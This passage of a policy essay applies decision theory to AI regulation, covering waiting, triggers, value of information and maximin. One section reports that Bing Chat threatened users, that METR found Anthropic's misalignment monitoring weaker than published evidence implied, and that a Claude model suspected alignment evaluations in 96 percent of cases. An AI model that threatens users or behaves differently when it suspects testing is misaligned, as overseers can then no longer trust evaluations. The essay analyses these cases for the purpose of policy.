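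Existing law lowers the cost of waiting. If it already provided two-fifths of the protection that the rule in the example would give, the rule would gain $20 billion a year instead of $40 billion when p is 1 percent, and its average benefit would fall to $5 billion. Waiting would pay for itself after one later year instead of three, and acting now would be better only if repeal cost less than about $10 billion. This is a good argument for waiting on discrimination or fraud, where agencies already have laws they can enforce. Consumer law offers much less protection against a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, because it mostly applies after the harm has happened.

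His argument also assumes that a government that waits holds a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when firms should adopt AI, cites work by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal on what that requires: a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make at the end. A company deciding whether to build a factory usually has all three. A legislature may not be able to pass a law quickly when it needs one, and with heavy-tailed losses nobody can say how much it might lose while it waits.

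Rinehart would leave speculative risks to the federal government and thinks that, for existential risks, detecting danger matters more than preventing it. But much of the evidence of danger is inside companies. A government that waits without access to companies' test results may learn nothing in a year, in which case it loses $15 billion. His argument therefore supports at least one kind of AI bill, a law that requires developers to report what they find.

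### Building the power to regulate first

Winter and Bullock want governments to build capacity before imposing heavy rules, an approach they call radical optionality. Their plan would give regulators flexible legal authority, have developers report to a federal agency, protect employees who warn the government about dangers even when nobody has broken a law, and create a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. They estimate that the dropped Commerce Department plan would have required about one email every few months from each of roughly five companies.

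Their main argument is that early preparation shortens the delay in adopting a rule. If building an agency again takes two years, a government that starts today can adopt the rule at most a year after learning that p is 1 percent. If it starts only after learning this, the delay is two years.

An agency that was ready at the end of the first year would be worth about $38 billion, the present value of those two lost years. A thousand engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, so preparing is clearly worthwhile. But the example does not support the almost unlimited spending that Winter and Bullock recommend. They claim that a measure with a 5 percent chance of helping would be justified a thousand times over. A 5 percent chance of saving those two years is worth about $1.9 billion, so the claim holds only for measures that cost less than $2 million. The limit would be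 higher for the larger catastrophes that Winter and Bullock have in mind.

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that regulators given new powers may find reasons to use them. In the example, adopting a permanent rule now instead of waiting costs $152 billion, so the $38 billion agency is a bad bargain if it raises the chance of such a rule by more than about 25 percentage points. They rely on elected politicians to prevent premature rules, and they left broader emergency powers off their list because governments can abuse them. The objection would be stronger against an agency that can license models than against one that only reads reports.

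Information and staff do not reduce p, so this strategy still gives up the first year's $15 billion of protection. It is the best plan when a rule would be hard to repeal and a year's delay would not make a later rule much weaker. If waiting entrenches the technology, an agency that learns p is 1 percent will then adopt a rule that does half as much good.

Options analysis also applies to laws that forbid regulation. Someone who opposes early rules because they are hard to undo has the same reason to oppose an early ban on rules. In 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Congress had no federal law to replace the state ones. Winter and Bullock argue that it probably would not have passed one or lifted the ban soon, so the country would have lost the chance to respond at the state or federal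 level.

### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date makes repeal automatic. If the rule in the example lapses after a year unless lawmakers renew it, and they renew it only when p is 1 percent, it is worth the full $682 billion. Experience with the Patriot Act suggests that they may renew it regardless, in which case it is worth $515 billion, the same as a permanent rule. Letting a needed rule lapse does more damage than renewing an unneeded one. In later years, an expiring rule does worse than a permanent one if lawmakers would let it lapse in more than a quarter of the cases where p is 1 percent, as a divided Congress might well do.

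A law with a trigger passes now but takes effect only if a specified event happens, such as a test showing that a model can help make biological weapons. This avoids the wait for new legislation, but it gives up the first year's protection and depends on a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger misses more than a quarter of the cases where p is 1 percent, a permanent rule does better in the later years.

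Fixed triggers can also go out of date. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such definitions. But the agency could then weaken them under pressure, which writing a trigger into law is supposed to prevent.

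Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, offer a way to keep a rule adjustable without relying on a regulator's promise. In their model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society and that nobody can scale back. People learn about the technology by using it and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about the harm or gains more from success. An adaptive speed limit is a cap on scale that the regulator resets each period to the level it would choose itself, given what it knows.

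They prove that no other policy in their model, including taxes, guarantees society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however biased it is. The firm may go slower than the limit. Because it is keener on the technology than society is, it would probably hold back only to avoid being stuck with a dangerous technology, which benefits society too. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon later. If a trigger depends on a promise to be strict in future, the regulator may prefer to be lenient when the time comes.

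The result assumes that the regulator can see how far each firm has scaled up and can stop it at the cap. A government without reporting rules, inspectors or legal authority can do neither. Gibson and Tang's advice to keep AI rules open to revision depends on the same abilities. The model also assumes that the firm, not a rival abroad, determines how far the technology goes.

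## How evidence arrives and what it is worth

In the worked example, a government that waits learns the true value of p after one year, with certainty and at no cost. Actual evidence about AI comes late, contains errors and costs money, and some of it would not change what a government does. Economists account for all of this with the value of information, which is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected result.

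Suppose again that p is equally likely to be 0 or 1 percent, so a permanent rule either loses $10 billion a year or gains $40 billion, and that the government must choose today. Without more evidence, it should adopt the rule, which gains $15 billion a year on average. If it knew p, it would adopt the rule only when p is 1 percent, and the average gain would be $20 billion a year. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $5 billion a year, or about $172 billion in present value at 3 percent, and no research on p can be worth more than that.

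The value also depends on how sure the government already is.

| Chance that p is 1% | Best choice without evidence | Net benefit of that choice ($bn a year) | Net benefit with perfect knowledge ($bn a year) | Value of the knowledge ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No rule | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | Rule | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | Rule | 35 | 36 | 1 |

Knowledge is worth most at 20 percent, where the government has no reason to prefer either choice. It is worth nothing if every possible answer leads to the same decision. For example, if p were either 0.3 or 1 percent, the rule would gain $5 billion or $40 billion a year respectively, so the government should adopt it without paying to find out which value is correct.

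### Errors, delays and quiet years

A test of an AI model can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. In the example, a miss costs the country a rule worth $40 billion a year, and a false alarm costs it $10 billion a year for a useless one. Suppose the government adopts the rule only after an alarm. If the test misses a share m of real dangers and raises a false alarm in a share f of safe cases, the average gain in billions of dollars a year is

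20 × (1 − m) − 5 × f.

The test is worth the amount by which this exceeds $15 billion, which the government could get by adopting the rule without testing anything.

| Real dangers missed | False alarms in safe cases | Value of the test ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 |
| None | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | None | 3 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 25% | None | 0 |

A test that is right 80 percent of the time is worth nothing here. After a reassuring result there is still a 20 percent chance that p is 1 percent, which is just enough to justify the rule, so the government can adopt the rule whatever the result. Two such tests are worth $2.4 billion a year together if their errors are independent, because two reassuring results lower the chance to about 6 percent. The second test adds nothing if the same flaw causes the errors in both.

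Evidence is also worth less the longer a government has to wait for it. If the rule is permanent, waiting for perfect knowledge gains $152 billion if the knowledge takes one year to arrive and $77 billion if it takes five, but loses $4 billion if it takes ten.

The most common evidence, that no catastrophe has happened yet, is very weak. A year without a catastrophe is 99 percent as likely if p, the annual probability of catastrophe, is 1 percent as it is if p is 0. If the government starts with even odds on these two values, it would need 138 such years before the chance that p is 1 percent fell to 20 percent, low enough to reasonably do without the rule.

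### If time reveals the danger

Economists have modelled how a society should adopt a new technology while it learns whether the technology is dangerous. Their advice differs mostly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that evidence about a new technology's dangers arrives with time, whether or not anybody is using the technology. In their model, the technology raises economic growth but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date, and some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

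Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. In one illustration, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the adopting industries would be unable to abandon the technology. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

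In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when people misuse it, and because with fast growth most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years' delay loses little of their value. The result reverses if the damage in an industry is smaller than what the technology produces there. Firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and one remedy in the model is to ban it in the most dangerous industries until a set date.

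All of this assumes that people learn just as much without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this for simplicity, although they also think people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. In their illustration, people learn slowly. One quiet year lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 19.2 percent, and twenty lower it to 8.4 percent.

### If use reveals the danger

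Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model in which people can discover harm in the first period only by using AI. If AI is harmful, adopting it in a third of the economy gives a one-in-three chance of finding out before the second period.

Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it also does damage of 4 if it turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If use reveals harm and society can then abandon AI, it should adopt AI fully and at once at any chance up to 39 percent, because the first period is an experiment that it can end. (These figures follow from the payoffs in the model. The 2024 draft misprints some of its formulas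 for the thresholds.)

If society can't abandon AI, the experiment is riskier. Society should then adopt AI fully only if the chance of harm is below 15 percent. At 25 percent, it should adopt AI in half the economy and see what happens, and above about 29 percent it should not start. The next table shows Gans's general results on how the prospect of learning changes early adoption. In the table, an optimist would adopt AI on present beliefs and a pessimist would not.

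| Source of evidence | If society can reverse adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Time or laboratory research | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

Gans thinks laboratory research works best where a product behaves the same inside and outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes good essays, but not what happens to schools when every pupil has one.

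### Small tests and speed limits

A government can also let a few people use the technology first. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this approach. A developer releases an AI system to a limited group, and a larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the system is. The regulator then either approves a general release or makes the developer withdraw the system. If the regulator is confident enough at the start, it skips the test.

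The best test size balances the chance of learning against the harm done during the test. Suppose that the chance of learning rises with the square root of the share of the population included, and that certain knowledge would be worth as much as the expected net harm of a full release during the test period. Testing on everyone would then have no net benefit. Testing on a quarter of the population would have the largest net benefit, with a 50 percent chance of learning and 25 percent of the expected harm.

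In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox", where firms try new products on limited groups of customers. More than 50 regulators have copied it, and governments have run similar pilots for self-driving cars. The case for such trials depends on the harm from a test being proportional to its size and ending when the system is withdrawn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo derive an adaptive speed limit from a model in which people learn about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. The two can interact, since a side effect may appear only after many people have used the technology for long enough. The limit guarantees that society does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself, using only its own evidence.

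The value of that guarantee depends on the regulator's evidence. A regulator with no evidence of its own sets its cap according to its initial beliefs and never has a reason to change it. It may permanently stop a good technology if those beliefs are too pessimistic, or permit a dangerous one at full scale if they are too optimistic. Koh and Sanguanmoo take the regulator's evidence as given, so their result does not show how the regulator should get more.

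### Which assumption fits frontier AI

For everyday harms, Gans's assumption is close to the truth. Letting customers talk to chatbots showed that the chatbots invent refund policies, and the companies that host these systems can change them or switch them off. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects serious problems in cybersecurity and biology but believes the way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn".

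Releasing a model and watching for harm is a poor way to learn about catastrophes. If it takes an outbreak to show that a model can help make a pathogen, the experiment costs $10 trillion. Keeping the test small doesn't help much, because one malicious person among a thousand testers could start the same pandemic as one among a billion users. Withdrawing the model afterwards would not stop the virus. Guerreiro and colleagues count red-teaming, in which a developer pays experts to look for dangerous abilities before release, as a kind of small test. For frontier AI, it is safer than testing on a small group of users because the developer chooses the testers.

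The assumption that waiting reveals danger fits catastrophic risk better, but only if somebody does research in the meantime. Someone had to design, fund and staff the laboratory trial of 153 novices, for example. How much evidence a year of waiting produces depends largely on how much research people fund. A pause likewise reduces risk only if people use it for safety work.

None of the four models deals well with the fact that developers keep replacing the technology under study. Each treats the danger as a fixed fact that people gradually discover, although Koh and Sanguanmoo do allow a dangerous technology to become safe as researchers find remedies. They don't allow a safe one to become dangerous. In the worked example, perfect knowledge of p is worth $172 billion if it stays true forever, but only $5 billion if it describes one generation of models and is out of date in a year.

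Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained is a fair point in favour of learning from use, but the lack of significant harm is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had been 1 percent, three years without one would still have been 97 percent likely.

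### Must proof come before rules?

Many people want governments to wait for evidence of harm before regulating AI, and some of them helped to defeat SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to the state's governor that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a more careful position, calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

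Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering it. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner.

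Their fifteen proposals are all process rules, such as registering frontier models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the fifteen in full and five in part. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, the creation of a government institute that studies AI.

Some evidence never reaches the public. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published what caused it. Other evidence is never written down, because lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a dangerous design may help the other side in a lawsuit. A firm that must document its risks can't avoid creating such records.

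Most of the critics' arguments don't apply to these proposals, since registering a model is not a highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

A stricter demand for proof does conflict with the arithmetic. In the worked example, the rule is worth having whenever there is more than a 20 percent chance that p is 1 percent. Suppose a government insists on being 95 percent sure that p is 1 percent before it acts, and has a test that is right nine times in ten. If the odds start out even, an alarm raises the chance to only 90 percent, so the government never acts. It gives up the $17.5 billion a year it would have gained on average by following the test.

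Evidence is worth more to a government that won't act without proof than to one that will. Perfect knowledge is worth $20 billion a year to a government that would otherwise do nothing, compared with $5 billion to one that would otherwise adopt the rule. People who want proof of harm before developers bear any burden should therefore be among the strongest supporters of rules that would produce it.

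Opponents also say that process rules cost money and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, such as risk assessments and staged releases. But if firms would do these things anyway, requiring them adds less evidence as well as less cost. They also answer that legislators would still have to decide to pass stricter rules, and would do so because of what they had learned. That is persuasive if the evidence is sound, but less so if a false alarm frightens legislators into overreacting.

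A further objection, based on the value of information, is that a little evidence may be worth nothing. In the example, a test that is right equally often in dangerous and safe cases has no value until its accuracy passes 80 percent. Beyond that, each extra percentage point is worth $250 million a year. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year therefore pays for itself if it raises accuracy from 85 to 86 percent, but not if it raises accuracy from 60 to 70 percent. A government should ask for enough evidence to change its decision, since weaker transparency rules may impose costs without any benefit.

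The critics could also say that governments should make companies pay for harm after it happens. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that such liability often works better than restrictions in advance if people learn about harms only by using a technology. A firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to choose a safer design, and the regulator doesn't have to guess which design that is.

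Guerreiro and colleagues show where liability fails. Developers tend to be more optimistic than everyone else about the harm their systems will do, so they expect to pay less in damages than society expects, and they take more risk. A tax based on expected harm could correct this, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic each developer is, and developers would exaggerate their pessimism to get a lower tax. Limited liability adds to the problem, because a firm can't lose more than it has, and no AI developer could pay $10 trillion. Liability is a reasonable way to handle refund policies and defamation, but for catastrophes a government needs some evidence beforehand.

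### What outsiders can see

Some of that evidence now exists because developers have let outsiders examine their work. The most detailed public record concerns Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with an independent review by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and expected the company to revise its public report along the lines the reviewers had discussed.

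METR was much less comfortable by the autumn. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

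The last point matters most for the value of the evidence. In the worked example, a test that misses a quarter of real dangers is worth nothing, even if it never raises a false alarm. METR could not show that Anthropic's methods would do better. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the reassurance holds only until the models improve.

The same review is also good evidence for giving outsiders access. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who could read only the published report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

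*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't show that the model would behave worse elsewhere, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it. Repeating the test with other artificial scenarios doesn't help, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the next, and the tests will then share the same error.

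Capability tests give clearer evidence. If a model solves a virology problem, the examiner knows it can, though a model that fails might be holding back. Governments are therefore likely to have good evidence of what models can do long before they have good evidence of what models will do unprompted. A rule that depends on proof of misaligned behaviour may not take effect for a long time.

Evidence from everyday use is also patchy. In November 2026, Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas argued for a standard, independently verified system for tracking the harms AI does, in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, published by Knowledge at Wharton. Such a system would support the kind of learning Gans describes, since regulators can learn about harms from use only if someone counts them. It would provide little evidence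 about catastrophes that have not happened.

### Forecasts that ran slow

A government can also act on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who had assumed that what the company heads predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

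Todd expected more progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. The biosecurity experts who did not expect a model to match virologists on a troubleshooting test before 2030 also underestimated progress.

Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, including the one for FrontierMath, although they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, and found that measured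 progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

Planning to have a rule ready just in time is expensive if dangerous models arrive earlier than forecast. Suppose a rule takes two years to prepare, and forecasters expect dangerous models in three years. The government can wait a year and still have the rule ready on time. If the models arrive after eighteen months, the country goes another eighteen months without the rule, which costs $60 billion if p is then 1 percent. If the models arrive eighteen months later than forecast, the country wastes $15 billion on a rule it doesn't yet need. With these numbers, a government that can't tell whether the forecasts are too early or too late should start early.

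These scorecards measure capability, but a regulator also needs to know about harm. Models did far better at mathematics than Todd expected, which suggests that any forecast of the form "not before 2030" deserves a wide margin. It doesn't follow that catastrophe is more likely than the biosecurity panels thought.

Better forecasts may soon be easy to get. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can answer conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. A regulator's main question, how much a particular rule would change the probability of disaster, is also conditional.

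### Rules take years and models take months

Evidence also has to reach someone who can act on it before it goes out of date. Anthropic's report described the situation as of 15 July 2026. METR published its review 97 days later, on 20 October. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 20 days after the review, and had also released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Nobody was slow by government standards, but METR's outside review was already about older models when it was published.

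Legislation is at least ten times slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The duties on makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, four years and four months later, and the first duties for high-risk systems will begin in December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal.

A government that waited for solid evidence about one model before starting to legislate would therefore be regulating a model that people had long since stopped using. This counts against rules about particular models, but much less against rules that require the same evidence about every new model. A duty to test each frontier model and report the results needs no new law when a developer releases the next version, although officials would have to keep the tests up to date.

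When evidence starts to accumulate also depends on when a duty to report test results begins. If a country had begun work on such a duty in July 2026, when Anthropic's report was current, and had moved as fast as the EU did on its rules for general-purpose models, it would receive its first mandatory test results in November 2030.

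## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Until better evidence arrives, a government has to decide about AI without a probability it trusts. Decision theorists have several criteria for such choices. In the worked example, p is either 0 or 1 percent, and the rule halves p at a cost of $10 billion a year. For each value of p, the table shows the cost of the rule plus the expected loss, and the regret, which is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for that value.

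| | If p is 0 ($bn a year) | If p is 1% ($bn a year) | Worst case ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost without the rule | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total cost with the rule | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Regret without the rule | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Regret with the rule | 10 | 0 | 10 |

### Four criteria

The usual criterion is expected value. The government makes a best guess at the chance that p is 1 percent and compares average costs. As before, it adopts the rule if that chance is above 20 percent.

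Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Both options cost most when p is 1 percent, and in that case the rule reduces the total cost from $100 billion to $60 billion. A government using maximin therefore adopts the rule, regardless of how likely it is that p is 1 percent.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Acting needlessly costs $10 billion a year and failing to act in the dangerous state costs $40 billion, so the government again adopts the rule. Infrastructure planners often use this criterion and call it Least Worst Regret, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). Climate economists also use it, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of their work, calls it less conservative than maximin. The criterion can also handle disagreement about the discount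 rate. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) applied it to a range of rates and several climate models at once, and the result pointed to a rate of 2 percent.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg noted in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one whose mix they don't know, whichever colour they have to back. An ambiguity-averse government averages over several sets of probabilities but gives the worse ones extra weight. Suppose one expert is sure p is 0, an equally credible one is sure it is 1 percent, and the government doubles the odds on the second. The weighted average cost is then $43 billion with the rule and $67 billion without it. This government would adopt the rule if it thought the chance that p is 1 percent was above 11 percent,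 compared with 20 percent under expected value. With no extra weight, the criterion is the same as expected value, and as the weight grows, it approaches maximin.

All four criteria favour the rule here because 1 percent is far above the break-even point. They disagree when the higher value of p is smaller. The next table keeps the lower value at 0 and shows how high the higher value must be for the government to adopt the rule under each criterion.

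| Criterion | Adopt the rule if the higher value of p is above |
|---|---|
| Expected value at even odds | 0.4% |
| Minimax regret | 0.4% |
| Ambiguity aversion, with the odds on the higher value doubled | 0.3% |
| Maximin | 0.2% |

Expected value at even odds and minimax regret give the same answer because, with two options and two states, comparing the two regrets is the same as giving the states equal weight. A government that uses minimax regret to avoid guessing probabilities therefore chooses as if it had guessed 50 percent. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the assumption that unknown probabilities are equal "essentially arbitrary".

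### The trap in maximin

The costs above include expected losses, but in any given year the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. If the government applies maximin to final outcomes instead, the worst case without the rule is a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the worst case with it is the same catastrophe plus the $10 billion spent on the rule, so it should reject the rule. It should also reject a rule that cut p by 99.9 percent, because the catastrophe would still be possible, yet pay up to $10 trillion a year for a rule that made the catastrophe impossible.

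Minimax regret avoids this problem. In a year when the rule would have stopped a catastrophe, the regret from not having it is $9,990 billion, while the largest regret from having it is still $10 billion. One reason to prefer regret, given in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, is that a planner who looks only at the worst cost will choose whatever is least bad in the disaster scenario, even if the choice makes almost no difference there.

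But regret over final outcomes goes wrong in the other direction. It favours any rule that costs less than $5 trillion a year and would stop the catastrophe in some conceivable year, however unlikely that year is.

Both criteria give more sensible answers when the government applies them to expected losses. The government therefore still needs possible values for the probability p, though it doesn't have to decide which is right. It also needs an upper limit on losses, because without one there may be no worst case to compare, as Weitzman's dismal theorem illustrates.

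### Sunstein's conditions

In *Maximin*, Cass Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He makes exceptions for very bad outcomes that are reasonably likely, unlikely outcomes so bad that their expected cost is still high, heavy tails, and cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis might already justify action in the first two cases, so maximin matters mainly when the tail is heavy or probabilities cannot be assigned. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein argues that officials may need maximin when they lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

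His conditions build on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when people can't rely on probabilities, care little for what they might gain above a guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would take the second. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, and deciding whether it is requires some judgement about its probability.

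One objection is that these conditions make maximin trivial, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if they gave up almost nothing to do so. Sunstein agrees that real policies seldom offer that choice. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. In his example, allowing a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but that would be foolish if a $10 million loss is tolerable.

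The rule in the worked example passes this test if it costs only $10 billion. But suppose it also delays AI by a month, postponing $33 billion of output a year. At p = 1 percent, the total cost is then $93 billion with the rule and $100 billion without it, so maximin still favours the rule. However, the rule would cost $43 billion a year in the safe state to save $7 billion a year in the dangerous one. Minimax regret and expected value at even odds both favour going without it.

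Economists have also objected that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection presupposes probabilities, and maximin is for cases without them. But he accepts that the objection has force when officials know the probability lies within a range, and he thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected span a wide range, but that isn't complete ignorance unless one thinks such forecasts contain no information.

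His strongest objection is that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability may, if it spends whatever it takes on the first, have nothing left for lesser harms that are 90 percent likely. In the worked example, a government using maximin would pay up to $50 billion a year to halve one danger. If it treated twenty such dangers separately, it could spend $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of US output, even if none of the dangers were real.

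Sunstein himself thinks that no simple criterion settles the hardest cases. He considers strong precautions reasonable when the danger is catastrophic, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that governments may sometimes take too many precautions. He also warns that regulation could prevent "miracles", very large gains of unknown probability that are the counterpart to worst cases.

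### The legal case for precaution

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that AI meets the conditions for maximin, because its future is uncertain and hundreds of experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. They give four replies to the objection that regulation would forfeit great benefits. First, many of the benefits bring harms, such as unemployment from automation, and regulation need not be a ban. Second, avoiding extinction can be worth giving up enormous gains, since human life is already valuable and people will go on innovating without highly capable AI. Third, governments could relax the rules in an emergency, for example if they needed AI to stop an asteroid or a pandemic. Fourth, they argue that there is a moral duty to take the safer path, partly because later generations could still choose to speed up.

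The point about bans is sound, and it favours rules that cause little delay. The reply about emergencies is weaker, because a country that has held AI back for years may not be able to develop a defence in the months before a pandemic spreads. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem but answer that it can't justify having no regulation at all. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much regulation is right.

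Their argument also relies on expert estimates, which fits badly with maximin. They cite the experts to show that the risk is substantial, and Tokson has defended the method behind such estimates. If the estimates are good enough to show that, they are probably good enough to set a range for p. The government can then use expected value or ambiguity aversion, which, unlike maximin, take account of how likely the danger is.

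Other lawyers rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before the science is certain. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that this principle now applies beyond the environment and obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk. It quotes Vanuatu's ambassador, who in 1991 told those who wanted conclusive proof of climate change, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The legal claim is contested, and the paper itself notes that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was a general principle of international law.

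Stricter versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 held that whoever proposes a risky activity should have to justify it. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told the US Senate that governments should prevent such activities until science shows that they will not cause damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* comes close to this by arguing that governments should not authorise AI products until people fully understand their potential harms, a standard that no developer of a general-purpose model could meet.

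Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong principle leads "in no direction at all", because every step creates some risk, including doing nothing. A government that followed it could neither permit a frontier model, which might help someone make a virus, nor restrict it, which might delay a vaccine. People usually escape this paralysis by considering only one of the two dangers. Opponents of precaution can make the same mistake in reverse. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, want an "innovation principle" under which speculative harms do not hold back concrete benefits, which amounts to ignoring a danger until it has done damage.

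### Weighing two kinds of error

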